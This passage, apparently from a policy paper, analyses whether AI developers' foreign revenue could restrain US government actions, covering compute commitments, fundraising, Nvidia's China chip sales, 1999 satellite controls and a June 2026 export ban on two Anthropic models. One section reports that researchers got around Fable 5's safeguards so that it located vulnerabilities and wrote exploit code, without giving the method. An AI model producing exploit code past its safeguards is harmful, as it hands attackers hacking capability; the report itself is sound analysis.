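This probably goes too far. Subscribers and businesses use the models much more than free users do, so American customers must account for more than a tenth of the cost. OpenAI also hopes to earn money from free users later, through subscriptions and advertising. Still, *c* could be well above the company average for foreign customers, which would make the loss correspondingly smaller. The loss also depends on who leaves, since a boycott by paying businesses would hurt OpenAI far more than a ban that removed free users as well.

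### Freed chips and fixed bills

A developer that loses foreign customers often still has to pay for the chips that served them. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, came to $895.4 billion in the November amendment. Of this, $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $447.5 billion before 2031. Totals based on the October prospectus were lower and varied with what they included, from $567 billion in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) to as much as $750 billion in Kahn's article.

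About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments relates to arrangements that a party can end, or that begin only if certain conditions hold, such as the supplier finding financing. Only $4.3 billion of that falls due in the first year, so cancellations or unmet conditions would do little to reduce near-term payments. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for compute under contracts with no fixed dollar amount, which the total excludes.

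If Anthropic has to pay for a chip whether or not it has a customer for it, losing the customer saves nothing, so *c* is zero and the quarter's loss is $5.1 billion. But Anthropic can cut its bill fairly soon, because about half of its third-quarter compute was the expensive short-term kind. Cape Fear Advisors expect it to give up capacity rented from SpaceX first. Either side can end those contracts on 90 days' notice once the initial periods run out in January and March 2027. Serving foreign customers cost perhaps $0.8 billion to $1.7 billion in the quarter, well under the $5.0 billion that Anthropic spent on short-term compute. By the middle of 2027, it could probably save the full serving cost and a little more, since the chips it gave up would be more expensive than average.

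Anthropic might prefer to keep the chips. It was paying a premium to rent chips, which suggests that it had more demand than it could meet. It could sell the freed capacity to customers waiting at home, if there are enough of them.

Anthropic could also give the freed chips to its researchers. If *c* is between 0.15 and 0.30, the chips serving foreign customers are 9 to 17 percent of all its compute, and reassigning them would increase the compute available for everything else by roughly an eighth to a third. Not all of these chips would suit the largest training runs, which need many chips connected closely together, because capacity for serving customers can be spread over many sites. But Epoch AI found that other developers use most of their research compute for work other than final training runs, and much of that work can run on smaller groups of chips. Losing foreign customers could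 therefore speed up research for the first few months. Research would slow later, when Anthropic ordered fewer chips than it otherwise would have.

A rough budget for the year from October 2026 combines the fixed bills with the lost sales. It assumes that revenue stays at its third-quarter level. This is pessimistic, because Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had reached $80 billion by the end of October. The budget also assumes that Anthropic pays the full $69.8 billion and finds no new customers for the freed chips.

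| Year from October 2026 | With foreign customers | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $67.8 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Costs other than compute | $18.5 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Committed payments | $69.8 billion | $69.8 billion |
| Shortfall | $20.5 billion | $40.9 billion |

Losing every foreign customer at once would double the shortfall. But Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the proceeds of the share sale would raise that to about $211 billion, five times the doubled shortfall. It would not have to give up any of the chips it had ordered for that year.

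The commitments are harder to meet from October 2027 to the end of 2030, when they average about $116 billion a year. With revenue still held constant, Anthropic would run out of money after almost four years if it kept its foreign customers and after about three if it lost them, though it would presumably cancel what commitments it could before then. Investors would not want to own the company in either case, and the difference between the two is small compared with the effect of assuming that sales stop growing. Anthropic signed these contracts expecting to be several times larger by 2030, so future foreign sales matter more for its compute than current ones.

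### Equity, debt and suppliers' money

Selling shares currently brings in much more money than foreign customers do. According to Anthropic (2026), the company itself sold 956 million shares at $83 in its IPO, raising $79.4 billion before fees. That is about seven times what foreign customers paid in the preceding nine months, and more than the compute payments due over the next year. The underwriters also have an option to buy another 147 million shares, worth $12.2 billion at the same price.

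Part of the equity comes from the companies that sell Anthropic its compute. Of the $65 billion Anthropic raised in May 2026, $15 billion came from large cloud companies, including $5 billion from Amazon, according to AllMind. The investment firm InterCapital reports that in April Amazon promised up to $25 billion of new equity, when Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud division. In effect, Amazon can finance up to a quarter of those sales itself. Amazon would be unlikely to withdraw over the loss of a few foreign customers, because that would put its own sales at risk. But it invests because it expects Anthropic to pay for the other three-quarters eventually, and Anthropic needs customers to do that.

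Direct borrowing is a smaller source of funds for Anthropic, which had $14.8 billion of unused credit at the end of September. Other companies do more of the borrowing that pays for its compute. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) described a reported plan in which a separate company would borrow about $36 billion, buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. The search for lenders was still under way in June. Such a plan keeps the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet, but the lenders are repaid only if Anthropic keeps paying rent.

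Other suppliers are in a similar position. Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that some of them need outside financing to buy chips and build data centers, and that if they can't get it, Anthropic may receive its capacity late, at a higher price or not at all. Cape Fear Advisors note that $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, lapses if Lambda does not secure the lease on its facility. A bank deciding whether to lend to Lambda will want to know whether Anthropic can pay. Bad news about Anthropic's foreign sales could therefore discourage lenders and leave Anthropic with fewer chips, even before it missed a payment.

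Google and Meta have the simplest arrangement because a parent company with large profits pays for their compute. In 2024, Alphabet generated $125 billion in cash from operations and spent $52.5 billion on property and equipment, mostly servers and data centers. Meta generated $91 billion in cash from operations. Alphabet could buy the same chips even if Gemini had no sales abroad, provided its managers thought the purchase worthwhile. Even a foreign boycott of Alphabet's advertising would have to be very large to force a cut in this spending.

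### How a lost market affects fundraising

Investors in a fast-growing company pay mostly for its future sales. The analyst interviewed by Morningstar put one possible IPO valuation of Anthropic at about 31 times its July revenue run rate, and still more than ten times its projected 2028 sales of roughly $190 billion to $200 billion. If investors learned that Anthropic would never sell abroad again, they would stop counting both its current foreign revenue and all the foreign growth they had expected.

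Anthropic's IPO shows how large this effect could be. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the IPO valued the company at $1.5 trillion, so the shares it sold were about 5.3 percent of the total. If Anthropic had permanently lost its foreign markets just before the sale, and its value had fallen by a third, in line with the foreign share of revenue, the same shares would have raised $52.9 billion, or $26.5 billion less. That shortfall is larger than the loss of funds from foreign sales over a full year, which is about $17 billion under the formula with *c* at 0.15.

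The gap widens if investors expect sales abroad to grow faster than sales at home. If they thought foreign customers would supply half of Anthropic's eventual revenue, losing those customers might halve the company's value, and the share sale would have raised nearly $40 billion less. The gap could shrink if investors expected the foreign customers to return or domestic sales to replace the lost revenue.

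A company can still buy as many chips at a lower valuation, though, if it sells more of itself. At a value of $1 trillion, Anthropic could still have raised $79.4 billion by selling 7.9 percent of the company instead of 5.3 percent. Existing shareholders would have borne the loss by owning a smaller share. Founders often resist this because they lose votes, but Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They would keep it however many ordinary shares the company sold. A company has less money for compute when investors refuse to buy shares at any reasonable price, or when managers decide the price is too low and wait.

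Ordinary shifts in investor sentiment can also move the share price as much as the assumed effect. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, 34 percent above the IPO price set the day before. A fall of a third from there would have taken them to about $74, only a tenth below the IPO price.

The timing of a fall in foreign sales probably matters more than its size. Anthropic has already collected its money and can get through a bad year. A developer that still needs to raise large sums is much more exposed. OpenAI has told investors that it plans to spend about $600 billion on AI infrastructure by 2030, according to DoNews, and in 2025 it spent far more than it earned. If its foreign sales collapsed shortly before a funding round, the direct loss might be modest, but OpenAI could struggle to raise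 the rest of the money it needs.

### Foreign investors

Some of the equity comes from foreign investors. GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, was a lead investor in Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, co-led the round, and Temasek, another Singaporean state-owned investor, took part. The Qatar Investment Authority had joined a $13 billion round in September 2025. Fortune (2026) lists funds from all three countries among Anthropic's backers, alongside much larger American investors such as Amazon and Google.

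Investment from sovereign funds differs from customer revenue because a foreign government can direct it. Qatar's rulers could tell their fund not to invest in the next funding round, whereas the German government has no simple way to make thousands of German companies stop using Claude. But Anthropic's IPO has given it access to a much wider pool of investors, so if one sovereign fund stayed away now, the main effect would probably be a slightly lower share price.

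SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders and also paid the company $867 million in 2025. If all of that was for OpenAI's products, SoftBank supplied nearly 7 percent of OpenAI's revenue that year.

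## How a developer's losses reach government decisions

If every foreign customer left Anthropic tomorrow, the company would lose about $23 billion a year in sales at its third-quarter pace, including about $17 billion that it could otherwise have spent. Because none of that money belongs to the US government, the loss can change a government decision only through something officials care about, such as complaints from the company, a falling stock market, tax receipts, the trade balance or the official aim of spreading American AI.

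The table gives rough sizes for this extreme case, which is worse than any likely boycott.

| Route | Who bears the loss | How soon officials notice | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | The company, its staff and its investors | Days to weeks | About $17 billion a year in lost funds |
| Stock prices | Shareholders, mostly wealthy households and other companies | Minutes | Perhaps $500 billion of market value |
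| Tax receipts | The Treasury | A year or more | At most $3.6 billion a year |
| Services trade balance | Nobody in particular | One to two months | Up to $23 billion a year |
| Worldwide use of American AI | Officials responsible for the aim | Months to years | Hard to put in dollars |

### Lobbying

The developer is the first to notice when it loses customers. It knows within days which ones have left, and it has staff in Washington to lobby the government about it. It also has far more at stake than any single voter on the other side. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) uses this difference in stakes to explain why small groups so often get their way over large ones. The economist Luigi Zingales, whose work Akimitsu reviews, adds that companies with market power can better afford to seek political influence and have more to gain from it.

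Lobbying should work much better on standing rules than on single acts of force. A company will lobby for whatever restores its sales at the lowest cost. If a licensing rule is hurting sales, it will try to change the rule. If Germans are angry about an American cyberattack on a third country, the attack can't be undone, so the company would more likely ask for government contracts to replace the lost sales, or for diplomats to calm the Germans down. It also can't lobby against an operation it hasn't heard of, and intelligence agencies do not consult software companies about sales before they act.

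### Stock prices and household savings

Share prices react fastest. A one-third fall from its IPO price would cut Anthropic's market value by $500 billion. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was on course to lose about that much on November 12, 2026, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. Its shares fell more than 12 percent in early trading and pulled the wider market down, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026).

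Most voters would feel little of such a loss. The wealthiest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of household-held stock, and much of Anthropic belongs to its founders, employees and other companies. The economists Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek estimated in 2021 that people spend about 3.2 cents less a year for each dollar of stock wealth they lose. At that rate, a $500 billion loss would reduce annual spending by about $16 billion, or about 0.05 percent of US economic output, and even that assumes every shareholder is an American household.

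A general panic is another matter. In April 2025 President Trump paused most of his new tariffs a week after announcing them, when US stocks had fallen about 12 percent and investors had begun to sell government bonds as well. Markets can clearly change policy quickly, but that fall was more than ten times as large as $500 billion. A developer's lost foreign sales would have a similar effect only if investors took them as bad news for AI companies in general. (They might, since a few such companies make up a large part of the market.)

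### Taxes and the trade balance

The lost tax would barely affect federal revenue. Even if the whole $17 billion had been taxable profit, the 21 percent corporate rate would have brought in $3.6 billion a year, less than a tenth of one percent of federal revenue. The true figure is probably much lower, because Anthropic spends heavily on research and US law taxes some profits from foreign sales at a reduced rate.

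The losses would be more visible in the trade balance. A foreigner's payment to an American company for access to a model usually counts as an export of services, and the United States had a services surplus of roughly $300 billion in 2024. Anthropic's foreign sales now run at about 8 percent of that surplus, and OpenAI's might add another 6 percent. Both percentages are probably too high, because a sale by an Irish subsidiary enters the US accounts only through the fees the subsidiary pays its American parent.

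Still, a smaller services surplus does not in itself lower anyone's pay, and the Trump administration has mostly cared about trade in goods. It calculated its "reciprocal" tariffs of April 2025 from the US goods balance with each country, leaving out services, where the United States had a surplus.

The US government defends its technology companies' foreign revenue, often by threatening foreign governments. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on the digital revenue of large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. This case counts against the argument that foreign revenue encourages restraint, because concern for that revenue made the US government more coercive toward an ally.

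### The aim of having the world run on American AI

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which made selling American AI abroad an official aim. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), set a policy of reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to establish an exports program. Under the program, groups of companies propose complete packages, from chips and data centers to models, security and applications, and name the countries where they hope to sell them. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance.

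The Commerce Department had received 78 applications by July 2026, three times as many as it expected, according to the news agency IANS (2026) in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*. Officials worried that they had too few staff to process them. On November 16 the department named the first 33 groups, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence," the administration's new term for AI. US commercial diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers, and the groups will get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. In a second phase, which was due to open on November 30, companies can seek support for a single deal without offering a full package.

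It is too early to know whether the program has added any sales. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that the program could approve deals the industry would have pursued anyway.

This aim seems more likely to restrain Washington than tax receipts or the trade balance, because particular officials have staked their reputations on it. The Commerce Department will struggle to sell American AI as dependable if another department keeps cutting customers off. But the damage could take years to show, since countries don't often choose data center suppliers. The aim also gives Washington no reason to spare China, whose products the program is supposed to displace.

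The order's stated purposes include "continued technological dominance," and a government may also want other countries to depend on its AI partly for the leverage, much as Germany used its neighbors' dependence in the 1930s. Such a government would be careful with its customers while they could still leave, but would have less reason to be once they couldn't.

### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia's case is the best recent test of these routes, though in one respect an easy one. Nvidia was selling directly to the country the US government wanted to hold back, whereas American AI developers sell little there.

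Since 2022 the United States has required companies to get a government license before supplying advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license too. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips it could no longer sell, and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion of orders that quarter. Its shares fell about 7 percent the day after it disclosed the new requirement. In the previous financial year, 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue had come from China, including Hong Kong.

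Huang took the matter to Trump in person, and in July the government said it would grant licenses. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia would hand over 15 percent of the revenue. There was almost no revenue to share, because Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were only about $50 million, according to a summary of its earnings call by the software company VectorShift. The summary cites geopolitical problems and stronger Chinese competition.

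Trump went further in December 2025, when he said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. In January 2026 the government began to review applications one by one. The government's share rose to 25 percent. The chips traveled through the United States so that the government could charge a tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The government probably used a tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

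Huang defended selling to China by appealing to the government's own aims. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States. He also argued that export controls pushed Chinese companies to make their own chips, and that America would do better if developers everywhere built on its technology. He had estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year.

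Lobbying seems to have influenced officials. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, an article in The Information, cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. But lobbying is only one explanation. China had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets that American factories needed, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the H20 licenses to a deal on magnets. Some of the influence may therefore have come from China's role as a supplier rather than as a customer.

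The lost revenue also wasn't much of an emergency for Nvidia. In the quarter when H20 sales almost stopped, its total revenue rose 62 percent to $57.0 billion. Revenue reached $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, and Nvidia forecast $108 billion for the next one, assuming no data-center chip sales to China. Cloud companies elsewhere were buying everything it could make. Officials looking only at Nvidia's accounts would have found little reason to give way.

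The arrangement then broke down in both Washington and Beijing. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that H200 exports to China had been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing allowed the first deliveries in August under its own import licenses. Each approved company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, and a 25 percent share would have given the U.S. government about $600 million. In November about 600,000 H200 chips were in Hong Kong without Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. On November 17 Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them, according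 to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Political opinion in Washington had turned against Nvidia. Huang resigned after reports of an affair with a Chinese businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying. Four days later, the Commerce Department issued a tighter rule, which Dille (2026) describes in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* as the first policy response to the scandal. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Nvidia's value had fallen enormously the week before, for reasons that had little to do with lost sales, but the fall evidently did not persuade the department to wait.

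As of early December 2026, the government still considers H200 sales to China case by case and does not allow sales of Blackwell chips, the next generation. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and its rival AMD had lobbied the White House to remove or soften chip limits in the annual defense bill. They appear to be losing, because the last lawmaker whose consent was needed has agreed to attach three chip bills to the defense bill, which would ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The public mostly sides with the lawmakers. In a Reagan Institute survey described in *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (Prokerala, 2026), 64 percent wanted chip policy to prioritize denying China a military advantage in AI, and 24 percent preferred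 to let American companies sell abroad.

Nvidia's influence was limited. Over nine months it helped win permission to sell an older chip, but the company never won permission to sell its best ones. The concession also depended heavily on one executive's access to one president. An AI developer could probably get a similar concession on a licensing rule, but stopping a military operation would be much harder.

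### The 1999 satellite controls

The satellite industry shows how long a government can tolerate commercial losses. In 1995 and 1996, Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed on launch. Congressional investigators later concluded that two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, had given China useful technical advice while looking into the failures. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites, effective March 15, 1999, to the US Munitions List, which covers weapons and other military equipment. Manufacturers then needed State Department approval even to discuss many technical details with foreign customers, including those in allied countries.

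The US share of commercial satellite manufacturing fell from an average of 83 percent before the change to 50 percent after it, according to a 2006 article by Ryan Zelnio in *The Space Review*. In a 2007 survey by the Commerce Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory, companies blamed the controls for about $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006.

It is disputed how much of the decline the controls caused. The telecommunications crash of 2000 to 2002 cut satellite orders everywhere, and in a market that small, a few contracts can change market shares substantially. The euro lost more than a quarter of its value against the dollar in its first two years, which made European satellites cheaper. American companies had also just built most of the large Iridium and Globalstar constellations, so the years before 1999 may have been unusually good for them. The companies that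 answered the survey wanted looser controls, which gave them a reason to blame the rules for sales they might have lost anyway.

However, the European manufacturer that became Thales Alenia Space advertised satellites without controlled American parts and sold several to Chinese customers. A company usually redesigns a satellite to avoid a rule only if the rule matters to its customers. The controls probably caused a substantial part of the decline, but the 33-point drop is best treated as an upper limit on their effect.

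The satellite industry had complained for more than a decade when the Defense and State Departments concluded in a 2012 report that most communications satellites could safely come off the munitions list. In January 2013, Congress gave the president authority to move satellites off the list. Most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's more flexible controls in November 2014, but the ban on exports to China remained. Lost sales helped put the question on the agenda, but Congress acted only after the departments responsible for security had said the change was safe.

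A government might respond sooner to an AI developer's losses, since the developer is much larger than any satellite company was and its customers can leave in days instead of waiting for the next launch contract. But a 15-year delay would span several generations of AI models, and losses that took that long to change policy would not restrain a government in a crisis.

### When the government turns on a developer

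A government can also pressure the company that is supposed to restrain it. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that limits the use of a company's products in military contracts. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) traces the dispute to Anthropic's request for assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

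In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

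Anthropic's revenue grew enormously during the year despite the designation, so the direct cost to the company was probably tolerable. The designation matters more here for what it shows about the risk of opposing the government. Nvidia complained about a trade rule that most other companies had no reason to defend, but a developer that objected to a military operation would be opposing the department that had just punished Anthropic over a much smaller disagreement. The government also has other tools, including the export controls it briefly placed on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

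The dispute may have reassured some foreign customers, because an American developer refused its own government, and worried others, because the developer was punished for refusing. The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A German ministry could make the same argument about every American model it uses, and would also worry that the US government might influence the developer.

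### When a developer gives up the revenue itself

The argument for restraint assumes that developers want to keep their foreign customers. Anthropic gave some of them up on September 5, 2025, when it extended its ban on sales in China to Chinese-owned companies abroad. An executive told the Financial Times that this would cost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars." If that meant $200 million to $300 million a year, it was 4 to 7 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. (The actual loss may have been smaller, because some of these customers found ways around the ban.)

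Anthropic said that Chinese law could compel the companies it banned to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies could use its models to help rivals and the Chinese military catch up. No American law required the ban. Anthropic gave up the revenue for reasons the US government would largely share, in the same year that Nvidia was trying to keep its Chinese customers.

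Commercial interest may explain part of the difference. Nvidia earns money when Chinese companies buy its chips, while Anthropic gains if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips and cannot learn from its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly called for strict chip controls. A developer may therefore lobby to protect its sales in Europe while also lobbying for tougher treatment of China, and a government weighing both requests has no reason to interpret them as a request for general restraint.

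### Which acts foreign revenue could restrain

Foreign revenue is most likely to influence export rules that apply to a developer's own products. The developer can identify the rule, estimate the lost sales and propose a change, which officials can try and later reverse. It has a better chance if the customers are in friendly countries, because the official aim of spreading American AI then supports its case.

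A government might also limit what it does with foreign customers' data. In July 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, largely because of American surveillance, which put a great deal of American cloud business at legal risk. In October 2022 President Biden signed an order that limited electronic surveillance to what is "necessary" and "proportionate" and gave Europeans a way to complain. The restraint was modest, since American agencies went on collecting foreigners' data, and it took more than two years and a court with the power to halt the business. But it did apply to security agencies, which makes it better evidence for the argument than the chip or satellite cases.

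A cyberattack or a military threat against a rival such as China would be much harder to restrain. Anthropic's and OpenAI's foreign sales together are perhaps $42 billion a year, less than a twentieth of what the United States spends on its military. Only some of their foreign customers would leave over an attack on another country. Governments have accepted larger losses. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies imposed sanctions they knew would hurt their own companies. By March 2024, foreign companies had lost more than $107 billion by leaving Russia, according to a Reuters count.

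Officials planning such an operation would also have to predict the lost sales in secret, without the company there to make its case. If they believed that the operation was vital to national security, losing $42 billion in sales would be unlikely to stop them. The loss might dissuade them if they already doubted that the operation was worthwhile. It could also change how they carried it out. For instance, they might use the military's own software so that no foreign customer could trace the attack to a commercial model.

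## The June 2026 ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before any foreigner used either of its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1. This is the most direct case so far of a country giving up its own developer's foreign revenue, because the order itself stopped the sales. Officials did not have to guess whether foreign customers would leave over US actions against another country.

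### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organizations, for defensive work.

Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else, and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 1 p.m. on June 12, by Anthropic's account, the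 government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic argued that the flaw was minor. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

The letter covered foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could not obey the order while still serving Americans. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called Lutnick that night after realizing the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

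Ten days earlier, the White House had issued an executive order on AI that ruled out mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). That left export law as one of the few quick ways to stop a release. The ban on foreign access was therefore at least partly a way to take a product off the American market.

Anthropic's foreign customers had also contributed to the government's distrust. That spring, officials had approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, to receive an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic later told the officials it had added about 50 more. The administration suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came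 out. In this instance, contrary to the argument for restraint, selling abroad made officials more willing to act against the developer.

### The legal instrument

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a license for particular exports. The department can send one without first publishing a rule. Nvidia learned of the H20 license requirement in much the same way in 2025.

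The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

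Neither was an obvious fit. The regulation on military intelligence concerns specific countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying code or technology. Fable 5 customers send and receive text but never receive the model. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce didn't already have it. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order because it had employees in Canada.

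Commerce's Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter had also gone out without an interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review license applications, and a review might have given someone the chance to ask what the order would cost. But Commerce, which issued the ban, also runs the program to promote American AI abroad, so it had more reason than any other department to think about foreign sales.

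### The security concern

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Officials thought this gave the public access to dangerous hacking abilities. A US official said the government had run its own tests. Another official told Axios that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because they were less capable than Mythos.

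Anthropic disputed this. In its tests, every model could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, but many independent experts agreed. In an open letter described by SC Media, they argued that the technique only allowed secure code review, which is ordinary defensive work.

If the critics were right, the government gave up foreign sales for very little extra security, which makes the ban stronger evidence against the idea that revenue restrains governments. The ban is weaker evidence if officials had seen a more serious danger they could not discuss publicly, because almost any government would accept some lost sales to prevent a major cyberattack.

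### Permission for trusted partners, then for everyone

Commerce first relaxed the order on June 26. A second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to a list of approved American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use it again. Fable 5, the model that ordinary foreign customers had been able to buy, stayed under the ban.

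On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to a letter quoted by DW, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

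In its own announcement, Anthropic also said it would give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It promised to quickly report serious new ways around its safeguards, help develop a voluntary industry standard, and set aside staff and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Foreign organizations still could not use Mythos 5, and Anthropic was discussing their access with officials.

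### Foreign governments and customers

Foreign politicians mostly took the ban as a reason to build their own AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said, "It is never a good idea to have one option." *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collected reactions from seven French, British and Dutch politicians. The French politicians Bruno Retailleau and Édouard Philippe warned that other countries could "unplug" France. Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, said he wanted his Fable 5 back.

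No member of the Group of Seven (G7) threatened to stop buying American AI. At the G7 summit in Évian that week, French President Emmanuel Macron asked for more of it. He led talks on giving allies access through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". But as Hirschman would have predicted, buyers who mainly complain that they can't get a product have little leverage over the seller's government.

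Businesses were in a similar position. According to Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, Anthropic reportedly had more than 300,000 business customers and said its revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty and is Accenture's chief technology officer, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken the possibility of a cutoff seriously and that no alternative was ready. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity* that customers in allied countries also had no contractual remedy.

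Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive backup for some uses. He added that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centers or chips to make the administration reconsider. That gap may explain why the threat of lost customers did not stop the order.

### How much revenue Anthropic lost

The most detailed public estimate of the damage is *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), in which the forecasting company FutureSearch compares its forecasts from before and after the order.

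| Forecast | Before the ban | During the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue run rate in May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Chance of an IPO before May 21, 2027 | 88% | 78% |
| Market value 90 days after the IPO, median | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Market value 90 days after the IPO, pessimistic case | $750 billion | $627 billion |

The pessimistic valuation recovered to about $720 billion once Commerce lifted the order. FutureSearch attributed the small rise in the median to SpaceX's successful IPO.

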